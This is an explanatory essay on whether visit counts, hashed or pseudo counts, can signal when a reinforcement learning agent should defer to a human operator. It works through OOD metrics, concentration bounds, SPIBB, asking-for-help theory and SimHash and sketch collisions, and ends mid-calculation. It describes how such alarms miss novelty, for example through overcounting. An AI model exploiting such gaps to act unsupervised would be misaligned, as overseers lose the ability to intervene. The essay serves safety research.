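# Can Hashed Novelty Counts Tell an Agent When It Is Outside Familiar Territory?

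## What a novelty count is and why an agent might defer on it

A novelty count records how often a learning agent has already met situations like its present one. For example, a warehouse robot might have logged a million camera frames while carrying boxes between shelves. When a new frame arrives, the robot can carry on alone or stop and call a human operator. It seems reasonable to carry on if the log holds 4,000 frames like the new one, and to call the operator if it holds none. Handing a decision to a human, a mentor or a trusted fallback policy in this way is called deferral. Researchers developed novelty counts for nearly the opposite purpose, to draw agents towards places they had not yet explored, and a count that works well for exploration can still be a poor warning.

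In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives two examples: a robot's sensor readings are a state and a motor command is an action, while a patient's vital signs are a state and a choice of treatment is an action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The visit count n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, and n(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a there. For a robot on a grid of 100 squares, a table with 100 entries holds every n(s), and a zero means the robot has never stood on that square.

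This scheme fails when the robot uses a camera. A 640 by 480 frame has 307,200 pixels, and a moving shadow or a slight turn of the wheels changes thousands of them at once. Almost every frame is therefore a new state with a count of zero, whether the robot is in its usual aisle or in the car park, and an alarm triggered by a zero count would go off almost constantly. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) made the general point that in large domains, a count that is almost always zero doesn't help in judging how novel a state is.

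One fix is to count visits to groups of similar states. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) uses a hash function to turn each state into a short string, called a hash code. States with the same code fall into the same bucket, and the agent counts its visits to each bucket. The method relies on locality-sensitive hashing (SimHash is the best-known kind here), which makes similar states more likely than dissimilar ones to share a code. The designer has to choose the granularity, which is how finely the hash divides states. Buckets that are too large put the loading bay and the aisle together, and ones that are too small leave the robot with counts of zero again.

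The other repair uses a density model, which assigns each frame a probability learned from past frames. Training the model on a frame again raises that frame's probability. The relative rise is large for a new frame and tiny for one the model has been trained on thousands of times, and Bellemare and colleagues used its size to calculate a pseudo-count, a generalised visit count. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, an agent that sought out low pseudo-counts learned to move through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. Both repairs give approximate counts that depend on what the hash or the model treats as alike, which may differ from what matters to the robot.

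### The same number with opposite signs

In exploration, the agent receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward, usually β/√n, where n is the number of visits and β sets the strength. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 after a single visit, 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. The formula uses a square root because the typical error in an average of n noisy observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus is large where the agent knows little.

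A cautious, or pessimistic, rule subtracts the same term that exploration adds. The change matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn from a fixed log without further trials. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proposed a penalty on each option that shrinks as the option's count grows. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stressed how differently the two rules treat a rarely visited action. Exploration may favour the action, while the pessimistic rule identifies it in order to exclude it.

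*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of why the penalty is needed. Of two slot machines, the first pays 1 on average and the second pays 0, and each payout has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log holds many plays of the first machine and one play of the second. An agent that picks the machine with the higher average in the log has at least a 7.5% chance of choosing the worse one, however many plays of the first machine the log contains, because one lucky payout from the second is enough.

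Suppose the log now holds 999 plays of the first machine. With a 5% allowance for error, the penalty of Chen and colleagues is about 0.1 for the first machine and 3.2 for the second. An agent that subtracts these penalties picks the second machine only if that machine's one recorded payout was above 4, which happens about twice in 100,000 cases. If the agent instead adds terms of the same size, the first machine scores about 1.1 and the second, for a typical payout, about 3.2, so the agent plays the second. This is sensible when a bad pull does little harm and the agent will learn from it.

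Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, extended the reversal to deep reinforcement learning. They pointed out that a penalty on logged rewards changes nearly nothing, because every action in the log is familiar almost by definition. The agent has to subtract the penalty from the value it assigns to the action it would take next, which may be absent from the log. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this approach, correcting value estimates with a penalty based on pseudo-counts.

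To decide whether to defer, the agent compares the count with a threshold. If the count is too low, it does not act on its own policy. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors of unfamiliar conditions, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) write that a trained policy carries no assurance of good behaviour outside its training conditions, so the agent needs to recognise when it is outside those conditions in order to defer or revert to a safe controller.

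### Why caution asks more of the count

An exploring agent can tolerate an inaccurate count. If the count for a well-known aisle is too low, the robot wastes time there. If the count for an unknown corner is too high, the robot may get there late or never, and miss any reward there. Rezaeifar and colleagues describe learning with continued trials as self-correcting, because an agent that overrates an action tries it, receives the real return and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from a log can't correct itself this way because it can't try the action.

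An agent's first mistake may be irreparable. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They want agents to ask a mentor in unfamiliar situations, which depends on agents recognising those situations. Asking every time would be safe but useless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had already shown, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, that without further assumptions any algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Their solution requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

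Mistakes can also compound because, as Mittag and colleagues note, an agent's actions help determine its future inputs, unlike an image classifier's outputs. A robot that misses one warning and keeps driving may move further from familiar territory.

Some direct evidence suggests that a good exploration signal is not always a good caution signal. Rezaeifar and colleagues first tried random network distillation, an established exploration bonus that measures how badly one network predicts the output of a second, fixed random network. It performed poorly on their robot-control tasks, and their experiments suggested that it did not separate logged actions from unlogged ones sharply enough. They suspected that the method suited images and discrete actions better than continuous control, so the result does not rule out such bonuses in general. But it does mean that success at exploration is weak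 grounds for letting a signal veto an agent's actions.

### Rare, out-of-distribution, beyond competence, dangerous

A visit count measures how rare something is in the agent's history. The person who wants a warning usually cares about something else, which could be any of at least three things.

A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. A rare situation is not necessarily OOD. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an outlier can come from a sparse part of the training distribution without any distribution shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use traffic signs to make a related distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe,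 while a rare European sign with only a few training images is inside it, though the model may not have learned that sign. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how its engineers tuned the training, rather than because of a fault in the data.

That last sign is beyond the agent's competence because the agent would get it wrong, however familiar it is. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much an image classifier's competence differs from its training distribution. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images on which it had trained. Yet doubling the brightness of the test images lowered its accuracy only from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each wrong one. They also simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Even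 when the OOD images showed entirely new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most experiments, because those errors were on in-distribution images. *RoboMD* (2024) reports that many robot failures also happen within the training distribution and that some OOD inputs cause no failures.

How dangerous an error is depends on its consequences. A misread frame does no harm if the bumper stops the robot in time. This is one reason to judge the competence of the whole robot rather than its learned parts in isolation, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) do in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*.

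During a single night shift in the warehouse, the robot can find that rarity, difference from training, error and high stakes need not occur together. It rides the freight lift, as it does twice a year. The count is low, but the lift was just as rare in training, the robot handles it well and nothing there can go badly wrong. In aisle 3, the owner has fitted brighter lamps, unlike any in the training frames, but the robot steers as well as before. At the packing table, it misjudges the distance to some shiny shrink-wrap, as it has on many of its 5,000 earlier visits, and dents a carton. Then it crosses the forklift lane, as it has every night without an error, though an error there could kill someone. An alarm triggered by low counts would sound in the lift and perhaps in aisle 3, but not at the packing table or in the forklift lane.

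### Measuring the errors

Even if familiarity is all that anyone asks of the alarm, it can go wrong in two ways. A missed novelty is an unfamiliar situation that the signal reports as familiar. A false alarm is a familiar situation that it reports as unfamiliar. To measure either, a tester needs cases with known answers, and commonly takes the unfamiliar ones from a source on which the agent never trained. Suppose that a tester shows the robot 20 scenes of each kind and obtains these approximate counts:

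| Count | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 40 | 60 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | 15 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Familiar scenes | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If the alarm triggers only at a count of zero, it catches 15 of the unfamiliar scenes and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 6 catches 19 but raises four false alarms. Catching the last one requires a threshold of 60, which also triggers the alarm on 14 of the 20 familiar scenes.

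AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher novelty score, meaning a lower count, than a random familiar one. The unfamiliar scene has the lower count in 370 of the 400 such pairs in the table, so the AUROC is 0.925. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1.

FPR at 95% TPR (the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%) is the share of familiar cases flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the table, a threshold of 6 catches 19 of the 20 unfamiliar scenes and flags 4 of the 20 familiar ones, a rate of 20%. The metric uses only that threshold and doesn't measure how badly the detector misjudged the remaining 5%. Here, the one missed scene has a higher count than 14 of the 20 familiar ones.

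Papers differ in what they count as a positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD cases as positives, which matches the definition above. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ordinary images as positives, so its FPR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. With the table's numbers, that would be 25%, and it would measure missed novelties rather than false alarms. In robotics, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), the positives are typically failures and the negatives successful runs. A high AUROC may then show that a monitor predicts failure rather than recognises novelty.

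AUROC also stays the same whether unfamiliar cases make up half of the test or one in a thousand. This helps when comparing detectors but can mislead anyone who has to answer the alarms. If the robot meets 10,000 scenes in a shift, 20 of them unfamiliar, the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar scenes gives the operator 19 justified calls and 1,996 false ones. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) found more frequent false alarms in an audit of detectors for unusual events in surveillance video. With thresholds that caught 90% of the anomalous frames, the median detector raised 26,406 false alarms per hour of video (36,000 frames at the audit's ten frames per second) on the dataset for which it had been calibrated, and 32,456 on other datasets.

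## What an exact visit count guarantees

Suppose that the warehouse robot drives on a grid of 100 squares and always knows which square it is on. Its counts are then exact, and there is a good argument for letting it act alone where they are high and making it defer where they are low. The argument has four premises:

1. States recur exactly, and the agent recognises them when they do.
2. Each visit is an independent sample of how the state behaves, and that behaviour does not change.
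3. Enough samples limit the error in the agent's estimates.
4. An agent whose estimates are accurate enough acts safely enough.

Only the step from samples to error is mathematical. The other steps depend on the robot's surroundings and can fail even when every count in the table is correct. If the owner waxes the floor of an aisle after 5,000 visits, the count is still 5,000, but all those visits were made before the waxing. A crossing may have a count of 500 because the robot drove back and forth over it on one quiet Sunday, and those visits provide little information about conditions on Monday morning.

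### How many visits make an estimate accurate

Say that the robot sometimes skids on a certain square, with an unknown probability p. Its estimate of p is the share of its n visits on which it skidded. Hoeffding's bound, a standard inequality in probability theory, limits the chance that this estimate is wrong by more than some amount ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep the error within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot needs n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) visits. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least 3.69 / 0.02, or 185 visits after rounding up.

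Reducing the error takes many more visits than raising the confidence. Halving the error to 0.05 takes 738 visits, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 18,445. At the original error of 0.1, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 381. For a robot to have 95% confidence that 1,000 such estimates are all within 0.1, it needs 530 visits for each.

These numbers hold for any value of p, but they help little against rare dangers. Suppose that on 1% of the robot's visits to a crossing, a forklift comes round the corner too fast for the robot to avoid it. The probability of n visits without a collision is 0.99ⁿ, about 0.37 for 100 visits and 0.16 for 185. A robot that has made 185 safe crossings estimates the danger at zero. This is within the 0.1 error that Hoeffding's bound allows, because the true value is 0.01. Yet if the robot relies on this estimate for another 100 crossings, it has a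 63% chance of a collision.

A robot needs 299 visits to have a 95% chance of meeting this hazard at least once, and almost 30,000 if the hazard occurs on one visit in 10,000. The count at which a robot may safely act alone therefore depends on what can go wrong there. An error of 0.1 may be acceptable in the probability of denting a carton, but not in the probability of killing someone.

Accidents can also affect which counts anyone sees. If a collision destroys the robot, the robots still working have no collisions in their logs. Of 1,000 robots that each attempt 100 crossings, about 366 will finish, all with a count of 100. An owner who looks only at these survivors will conclude that the crossing is safe.

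Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, assume that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. They warn that the samples an agent gathers may still depend on one another in a subtle way, and they argue separately that their error bounds hold despite this. That argument does not cover a floor that has been waxed, because their analysis also assumes that the environment's probabilities are fixed.

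### Declaring a state known

Several learning algorithms use the count to judge whether the agent has enough experience. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) designed for efficient exploration, starts with every action in every state marked "unknown". Once the agent has recorded a set number of outcomes for an action in a given state, it marks that action "known" there and copies the observed frequencies into its model of the world. Until then, the model assumes that the action gives the largest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives the same reward forever. The agent plans with this model, so it tends to seek out unknown actions. A deferring agent could use the same marks and call the operator wherever R-max would explore.

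The proof that R-max works shows that, over any long enough stretch, the agent either earns nearly the best possible reward or has a reasonable chance of trying an unknown action. There are finitely many unknown actions, and each becomes known after a fixed number of tries, so the agent can't explore indefinitely.

Brafman and Tennenholtz's formula requires 64 trillion tries of each action on each square of a 100-square grid, assuming rewards between 0 and 1, a tolerated loss of 0.1 and a best policy whose average reward settles within 10 steps. Much of this is slack in the proof, and using Hoeffding's bound directly would reduce it to roughly two to three billion. The number is still large because a plan chains many predictions together, so small errors add up, and in this example the proof requires each transition probability to be accurate to within one part in 20,000. The figure of 185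 visits is for a single estimate with a generous margin.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) generalizes the idea behind R-max and similar algorithms. In its framework, a learner receives inputs one at a time and must either predict each output or answer "I don't know". When it answers "I don't know", it observes an outcome. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than ε, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The total number of "I don't know" answers must also stay within a limit known in advance.

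This is close to what the robot's owner wants, which is accurate decisions when the robot acts alone and a limited number of calls to the operator. The guarantee must hold even if an adversary chooses the inputs, so unlike a guarantee for inputs drawn from one fixed distribution, it covers agents whose actions determine what they meet next.

Counting exact visits is the simplest way to meet these conditions. If outcomes have no noise, the learner outputs "I don't know" once for each possible input and then stores the answer. For a coin's bias, the Hoeffding formula above gives the maximum number of "I don't know" outputs, so the learner can report the bias to within 0.1 after 185 tosses.

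A learner that knows more about the structure of its problem can say "I don't know" far less often. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only remembers groups may have to see every one. A learner that lists the possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker has to say "I don't know" at most 90 times. It can then predict correctly for groups with a count of zero, where a count-based alarm would make it defer unnecessarily. The framework guarantees accurate predictions only if the true rule is on the learner's list, which it would not be if the bar had two troublemakers.

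A learner that refuses to guess can also end up saying "I don't know" a very large number of times. Suppose that an output is "true" only when every condition in an unknown subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions holds. A learner that may guess can find the subset with at most 41 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong can have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times, since that number grows as 2 to the power of half the number of conditions.

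MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), which Strehl and Littman analysed, adds a bonus of β/√n to the value of an action taken n times. The bonus shrinks gradually as n grows, replacing the abrupt switch from unknown to known. Solving Hoeffding's bound for the error gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), which also shrinks as 1/√n, so the bonus is a form of error bar.

Strehl and Littman proved that an agent using MBIE-EB, or a related algorithm that works directly with confidence intervals, acts almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. The theorem does not restrict when the bad steps occur. An agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its world, and Strehl and Littman expect any learner to make mistakes once it arrives. The theorem also does not distinguish harmless mistakes from fatal ones, so it offers little assurance to an owner who fears a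 single disaster.

### Falling back on an existing policy

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) uses the count more directly for safety. Its method, SPIBB, is for agents that learn from a fixed log produced by an existing policy, the baseline. The aim is a new policy that performs better than the baseline and is very unlikely to perform much worse.

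SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the log for each state and compares the count with a threshold N. If the count is below N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action that looks best, in a model estimated from the log, among those with counts of at least N.

For example, suppose the baseline robot turns left at a junction 50% of the time, goes straight on 30% of the time and turns right 20% of the time. The log holds 400 left turns, 240 straight runs and, because the operators usually overrode them, 3 right turns. With N set to 20, the new policy defers to the baseline only on right turns, which it has too little data to evaluate, so it still turns right 20% of the time. The other 80% goes entirely to left or straight on, whichever has the higher estimated value.

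Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance in the real environment falls short of the baseline's by no more than

(4V / (1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA2ˢ/δ)) − estimated improvement

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. The estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the model. A larger N makes the square root smaller, as in Hoeffding's bound, but it also lets the new policy depart from the baseline in fewer places.

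This theorem matters mainly because N is a setting of the algorithm. An earlier guarantee required a high count for every action in every state, which real logs almost never provide. SPIBB can work with a log full of gaps because the new policy copies the baseline wherever the count is too low.

To give a useful bound, the theorem still needs far more data than the experiments used. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four actions, a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95. For a δ of 5%, a threshold of 20 makes the first part of the bound about 128, although every policy on this grid scores between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million, so the only evidence that a threshold of 20 is safe comes from the experiments.

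That evidence is fairly strong for small problems. On the grid, the agent moves in the direction it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, Laroche and colleagues generated a log, trained a policy on it and measured the policy's score. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%, where a rare disaster would show up.

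Ordinary learning from the log beat the baseline on average but produced disastrous policies fairly often, sometimes even with very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the log held only one or two examples of them, and when one of those happened to turn out well, the learner built its policy around it. SPIBB's scores in the worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline's, except that they fell slightly below it when the threshold was low and the log held only ten trajectories. When a random policy collected the data instead of the baseline, SPIBB was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less on logs of up to 20 trajectories.

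A rival method that subtracted a penalty for rarely tried actions also did well on average, but only when the penalty was finely tuned. If the penalty was slightly too large, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data, and ignored the goal. If it was slightly too small, the method behaved like ordinary learning. Copying the baseline avoids both problems because it gives the agent a sensible action where it has too little data.

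How much this helps depends on the baseline. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, when the baseline was very good, only SPIBB stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was poor and the logs were small, SPIBB was too cautious, and ordinary learning was safe and did better on average.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed version, which lets the agent take a rarely logged action less often than the baseline but never more often. The robot at the junction could then stop turning right. This version has no safety theorem, but it was safer than the strict one in most of the experiments. One likely reason is that a competent baseline tends to choose good actions more often than bad ones, so the rarely logged actions are often worth dropping. The advantage disappeared when the log came from a random policy.

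One extension of SPIBB replaces exact counts with pseudo-counts, so that it can handle states that never repeat. Laroche and colleagues tried this on a simulated helicopter, training a neural network on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. To compute the pseudo-count for an action in the current state, they took every logged state where the agent had chosen that action and added 1 minus its distance from the current state, or nothing if the distance was more than 1. Without a threshold, the network performed much worse than the baseline. With a threshold of 8 or more, even the worst 10% of runs improved on the baseline. But a pseudo-count of 8 can come from eight states identical to the current one or from 80 states that are each 0.9 away, and the safety theorem covers only exact counts.

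The other extension estimates the baseline from the log when the policy that produced the log is unavailable. The estimate is worst in rarely visited states because they provide few examples, and those are the states where the agent most needs a reliable fallback.

### When no state ever recurs

Brafman and Tennenholtz list as a central assumption that the agent always recognises the state it is in. Camera frames almost never repeat, so none of the guarantees above applies directly to a robot that relies on a camera. One way around this is to hash frames into buckets and count visits to each bucket. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues use distance instead of counts.

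In their model, the agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe. The agent never observes these payoffs, since in real life one sees only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. With a payoff of 0.999 on every step, the product after 1,000 steps is about 0.37. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, and an agent can meet that standard while almost certainly causing a disaster. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's product minus the agent's. They want total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, while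 the agent asks for help on an ever smaller share of the steps.

Similarity between inputs becomes informative under an assumption called local generalization. Suppose an agent takes the mentor's action for one input and uses it on another. The assumption is that its probability of avoiding catastrophe then differs by at most L times the distance between the two inputs from what it would be with the mentor's own action for the second input. The constant L measures how quickly advice gets worse with distance. If L is 0.5 and the nearest relevant answer came from an input 0.02 away, following that answer adds at most 0.01 to the risk on this step.

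Plaut and colleagues show that this assumption is not enough by itself. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help in the others. There are more sections than questions the agent can ask, but fewer sections than steps, so the agent has to guess in most sections and returns to them repeatedly. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps the product of the payoffs falls towards zero, even though the mentor would have been safe throughout.

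This is why the mentor's policy must belong to a learnable class that the agent knows. It is enough, for example, that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs do not cluster too tightly. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of two actions. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter condition on the class, and it is enough even if an adversary picks the inputs.

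The algorithm keeps a weight for each of a finite set of candidate policies and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. At each step it picks a candidate according to these weights and finds the action that candidate would take. It then searches for the nearest earlier input for which the mentor, when asked, chose the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it takes the action. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving the weights.

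Unlike a visit count, this rule gives the robot no familiarity with the packing table from the 5,000 trips it made there alone, because it did not ask the mentor on any of them. But one answer can be enough where the count-based argument needed 185 visits, since the mentor reveals an action directly and the robot does not have to infer the action's safety from noisy outcomes. The rule can also protect the robot from the forklift that strikes on 1% of visits, if the mentor knows to wait at the crossing. If the mentor doesn't know, the robot will copy the mistake and still have zero regret.

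Learning the weights limits how often the agent's choice differs from the mentor's, and the distance rule limits how much risk each difference can add. Multiplying these two limits gives the regret bound. If the inputs have D dimensions, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2D+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4D+1)/(4D+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

In that model, the agent's performance is judged on whatever inputs it receives. This misses failures in which one bad action leads to a state where every later choice is equally bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* closes this gap. Plaut and colleagues now compare the rewards that the agent and the mentor collect when they start from the same state and act separately. An agent that drives into a pit on its first move therefore gets no credit for acting perfectly once it is there. The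 agent is never reset, and there may be infinitely many states.

The proof has three steps. The first takes an algorithm that learns to predict the mentor's actions from constant feedback and modifies it to ask the mentor only occasionally. The second adds the distance rule, which turns it into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This last step requires local generalization to hold for the consequences of actions as well, meaning that the mentor's advice from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same probabilities for what happens next.

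Both the total shortfall in reward and the number of questions then grow roughly as T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)), so both eventually become negligible as a share of T, though this can take a very long time. With one dimension and a million steps, the expression gives about 32,000 questions. With ten dimensions it gives about 534,000, more than one for every two steps. A camera frame has a dimension for every pixel. The number of questions grows this way because the agent must cover the space with answered questions, and the number needed rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a log of earlier experience could greatly reduce the burden.

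Plaut and colleagues also defend local generalization with the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would mislead the agent, and a better representation would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know this representation or the value of L, but it does need correct distances to the earlier inputs. They acknowledge that this requirement is like asking for a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which does not yet exist.

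## How hashing produces counts and what its collision guarantees cover

A robot that counts camera frames needs a rule for which frames to treat as the same. SimHash, the rule that Tang and colleagues used most, divides the space of possible frames with random planes and gives two frames the same code if they lie on the same side of every plane. Their algorithm has seven steps:

1. Turn each state s into a vector g(s) of D numbers. For a greyscale frame of 640 by 480, these could be the 307,200 pixel values.
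2. Draw a matrix A with k rows and D columns, taking each entry from a standard normal distribution. Each row defines a plane through the origin. The matrix then stays fixed.
3. Set every count in a table to zero.
4. Let the agent act under its current policy, and record the states it meets.
5. For each state, compute the k numbers in A·g(s) and keep only their signs. These k signs are the hash code, φ(s).
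6. Add 1 to the count n(φ(s)) for each recorded state.
7. Update the policy, using the ordinary reward plus a bonus of β/√n(φ(s)). Then return to step 4.

Several details that suit exploration would have to change if the counts were used as an alarm. The count goes up before the agent uses it, so a new state has a count of 1. In the Atari experiments, the agent played 100,000 steps between updates, but a robot at an unfamiliar doorway needs its count immediately. The policy in those experiments received the last four frames but the counter used only the latest one, so a parked forklift and a moving one could have the same code. The algorithm also counts states rather than actions, so a robot that has always stopped at a crossing would have a high count there even though it has never driven across.

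### How likely two states are to share a code

Take two vectors with an angle θ between them, and consider the flat sheet that contains both. A random plane through the origin cuts this sheet along a line. Because the normal distribution favours no direction, every orientation of the line is equally likely. The line separates the two vectors only if it falls within the angle θ, out of a possible half-turn of π, so the two vectors get different bits with probability θ/π and the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π. The k planes are independent, which gives

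P(same code) = (1 − θ/π)ᵏ

The number of bits, k, sets the granularity:

| Angle between two frames | 16 bits | 32 bits | 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 10 degrees | 0.40 | 0.16 | 4 in 10 million |
| 30 degrees | 0.05 | 0.003 | practically zero |

The expected count for a new frame is the sum of these probabilities over all the logged frames. Suppose the robot has logged 5,000 frames in its current aisle, each about 10 degrees from the present one because the robot's path varies slightly. With 32 bits, the expected count is about 800. With 256 bits, the code is so fine that the expected count is about 0.002, and the robot would almost certainly raise a false alarm by calling the operator in an aisle it has driven thousands of times.

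Coarse codes cause missed novelty. If the robot rolls out into the car park, where the view is 30 degrees from each of a million logged frames, a 256-bit code gives a count of zero, as it should. With 32 bits the expected count is about 2,900, more than three times the figure for the familiar aisle, because each of the million frames has a small chance of sharing the new view's code. With 16 bits it is about 54,000. Tang and colleagues found both problems in Atari games, where 16 bits merged states that differed in important ways and 512 bits made trivial details look new.

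The expected count can also be far from the count in any particular table. If the million logged frames were nearly identical, nearly all of them would share one code. About three in a thousand draws of the planes would give the car park that same code, and so a count near a million, while the rest would give it a count of zero. Since the robot draws its planes once and keeps them, an unlucky draw would make it permanently treat the car park as familiar.

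The formula depends only on angles, which may not reflect how much a change matters for the robot's task. Multiplying every pixel value by the same factor leaves all the signs unchanged, so a camera that gradually loses half its light would still produce the same codes. A person lying in the aisle might fill 1% of the frame. If the change in those pixels is about as large as a typical pixel value, it turns the vector by at most 6 degrees, and the frame has roughly a 36% chance of sharing a 32-bit code with the same view of an empty aisle. A slight, harmless turn of the wheels can shift every edge in the picture and turn the vector further. When a harmless change produces a larger angle than a dangerous one, no choice of k will separate them properly.

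The obvious remedy is to change the vector g(s). Tang and colleagues tried an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a frame and reconstruct it, and passed its binary output through SimHash. They kept training the network while the agent played, which can change a frame's code. Earlier visits to that frame remain counted under the old code, so a familiar view may look new or take on the count of an unrelated view. Tang and colleagues recognised the need for stable codes and suggested slower training or much shorter codes, though shorter codes bring back the coarseness problem.

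### Table collisions

Two states can share a count because SimHash gives them the same code or because the table is too small to separate every code. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit codes, and far more with 256 bits, so a table with an entry for each is impractical. A dictionary that stores only the codes the robot has seen gives an exact count for each code, but it grows as new ones appear.

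A Bloom filter saves space by storing only whether the robot has met a code. It consists of a row of bits, all initially 0, and several ordinary hash functions that scatter codes over the row. To record a code, the robot sets the bit at each position these functions give to 1. To look up a code, it checks whether all those bits are 1. The filter never misses a recorded code, but it can wrongly report a new code as recorded if other codes have already set all of the new code's bits.

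The count-min sketch, which Cormode and Muthukrishnan published in 2005, uses counters instead of bits. It has l separate tables of p counters each. Each visit to a code adds 1 to one counter in every table, and the robot takes the smallest of the code's l counters as that code's count. Each of these counters includes all visits to the code, plus any visits to other codes that share the counter, so the smallest is never below the true count but may be above it.

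A short calculation limits the excess. After T visits in total, other codes have added at most T/p to a given counter on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that they have added e times this much or more (e is about 2.718) is at most 1/e. For the smallest counter to have such a large excess, all l tables must have one, so with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˡ

true count ≤ estimated count ≤ true count + eT/p

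With six tables of a million counters each and 50 million visits, the sketch overcounts a code by at most 136 with a probability of 99.75%. This bound is too loose if the robot calls the operator whenever a count is below 20, since a code it has never met could have a count well above 20. Overcounting is the unsafe error for deferral because it can stop the robot from calling for help, and the sketch makes no undercounting errors that would offset it.

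The bound is pessimistic if most visits fall on a few codes, because a code always uses the same counters. Tang and colleagues instead calculated the chance that a new code has any count at all. After N distinct codes, its counter in one table is still empty if all N went elsewhere, which has probability (1 − 1/p)ᴺ, or about exp(−N/p). The new code has a positive count only if its counters in all l tables are occupied:

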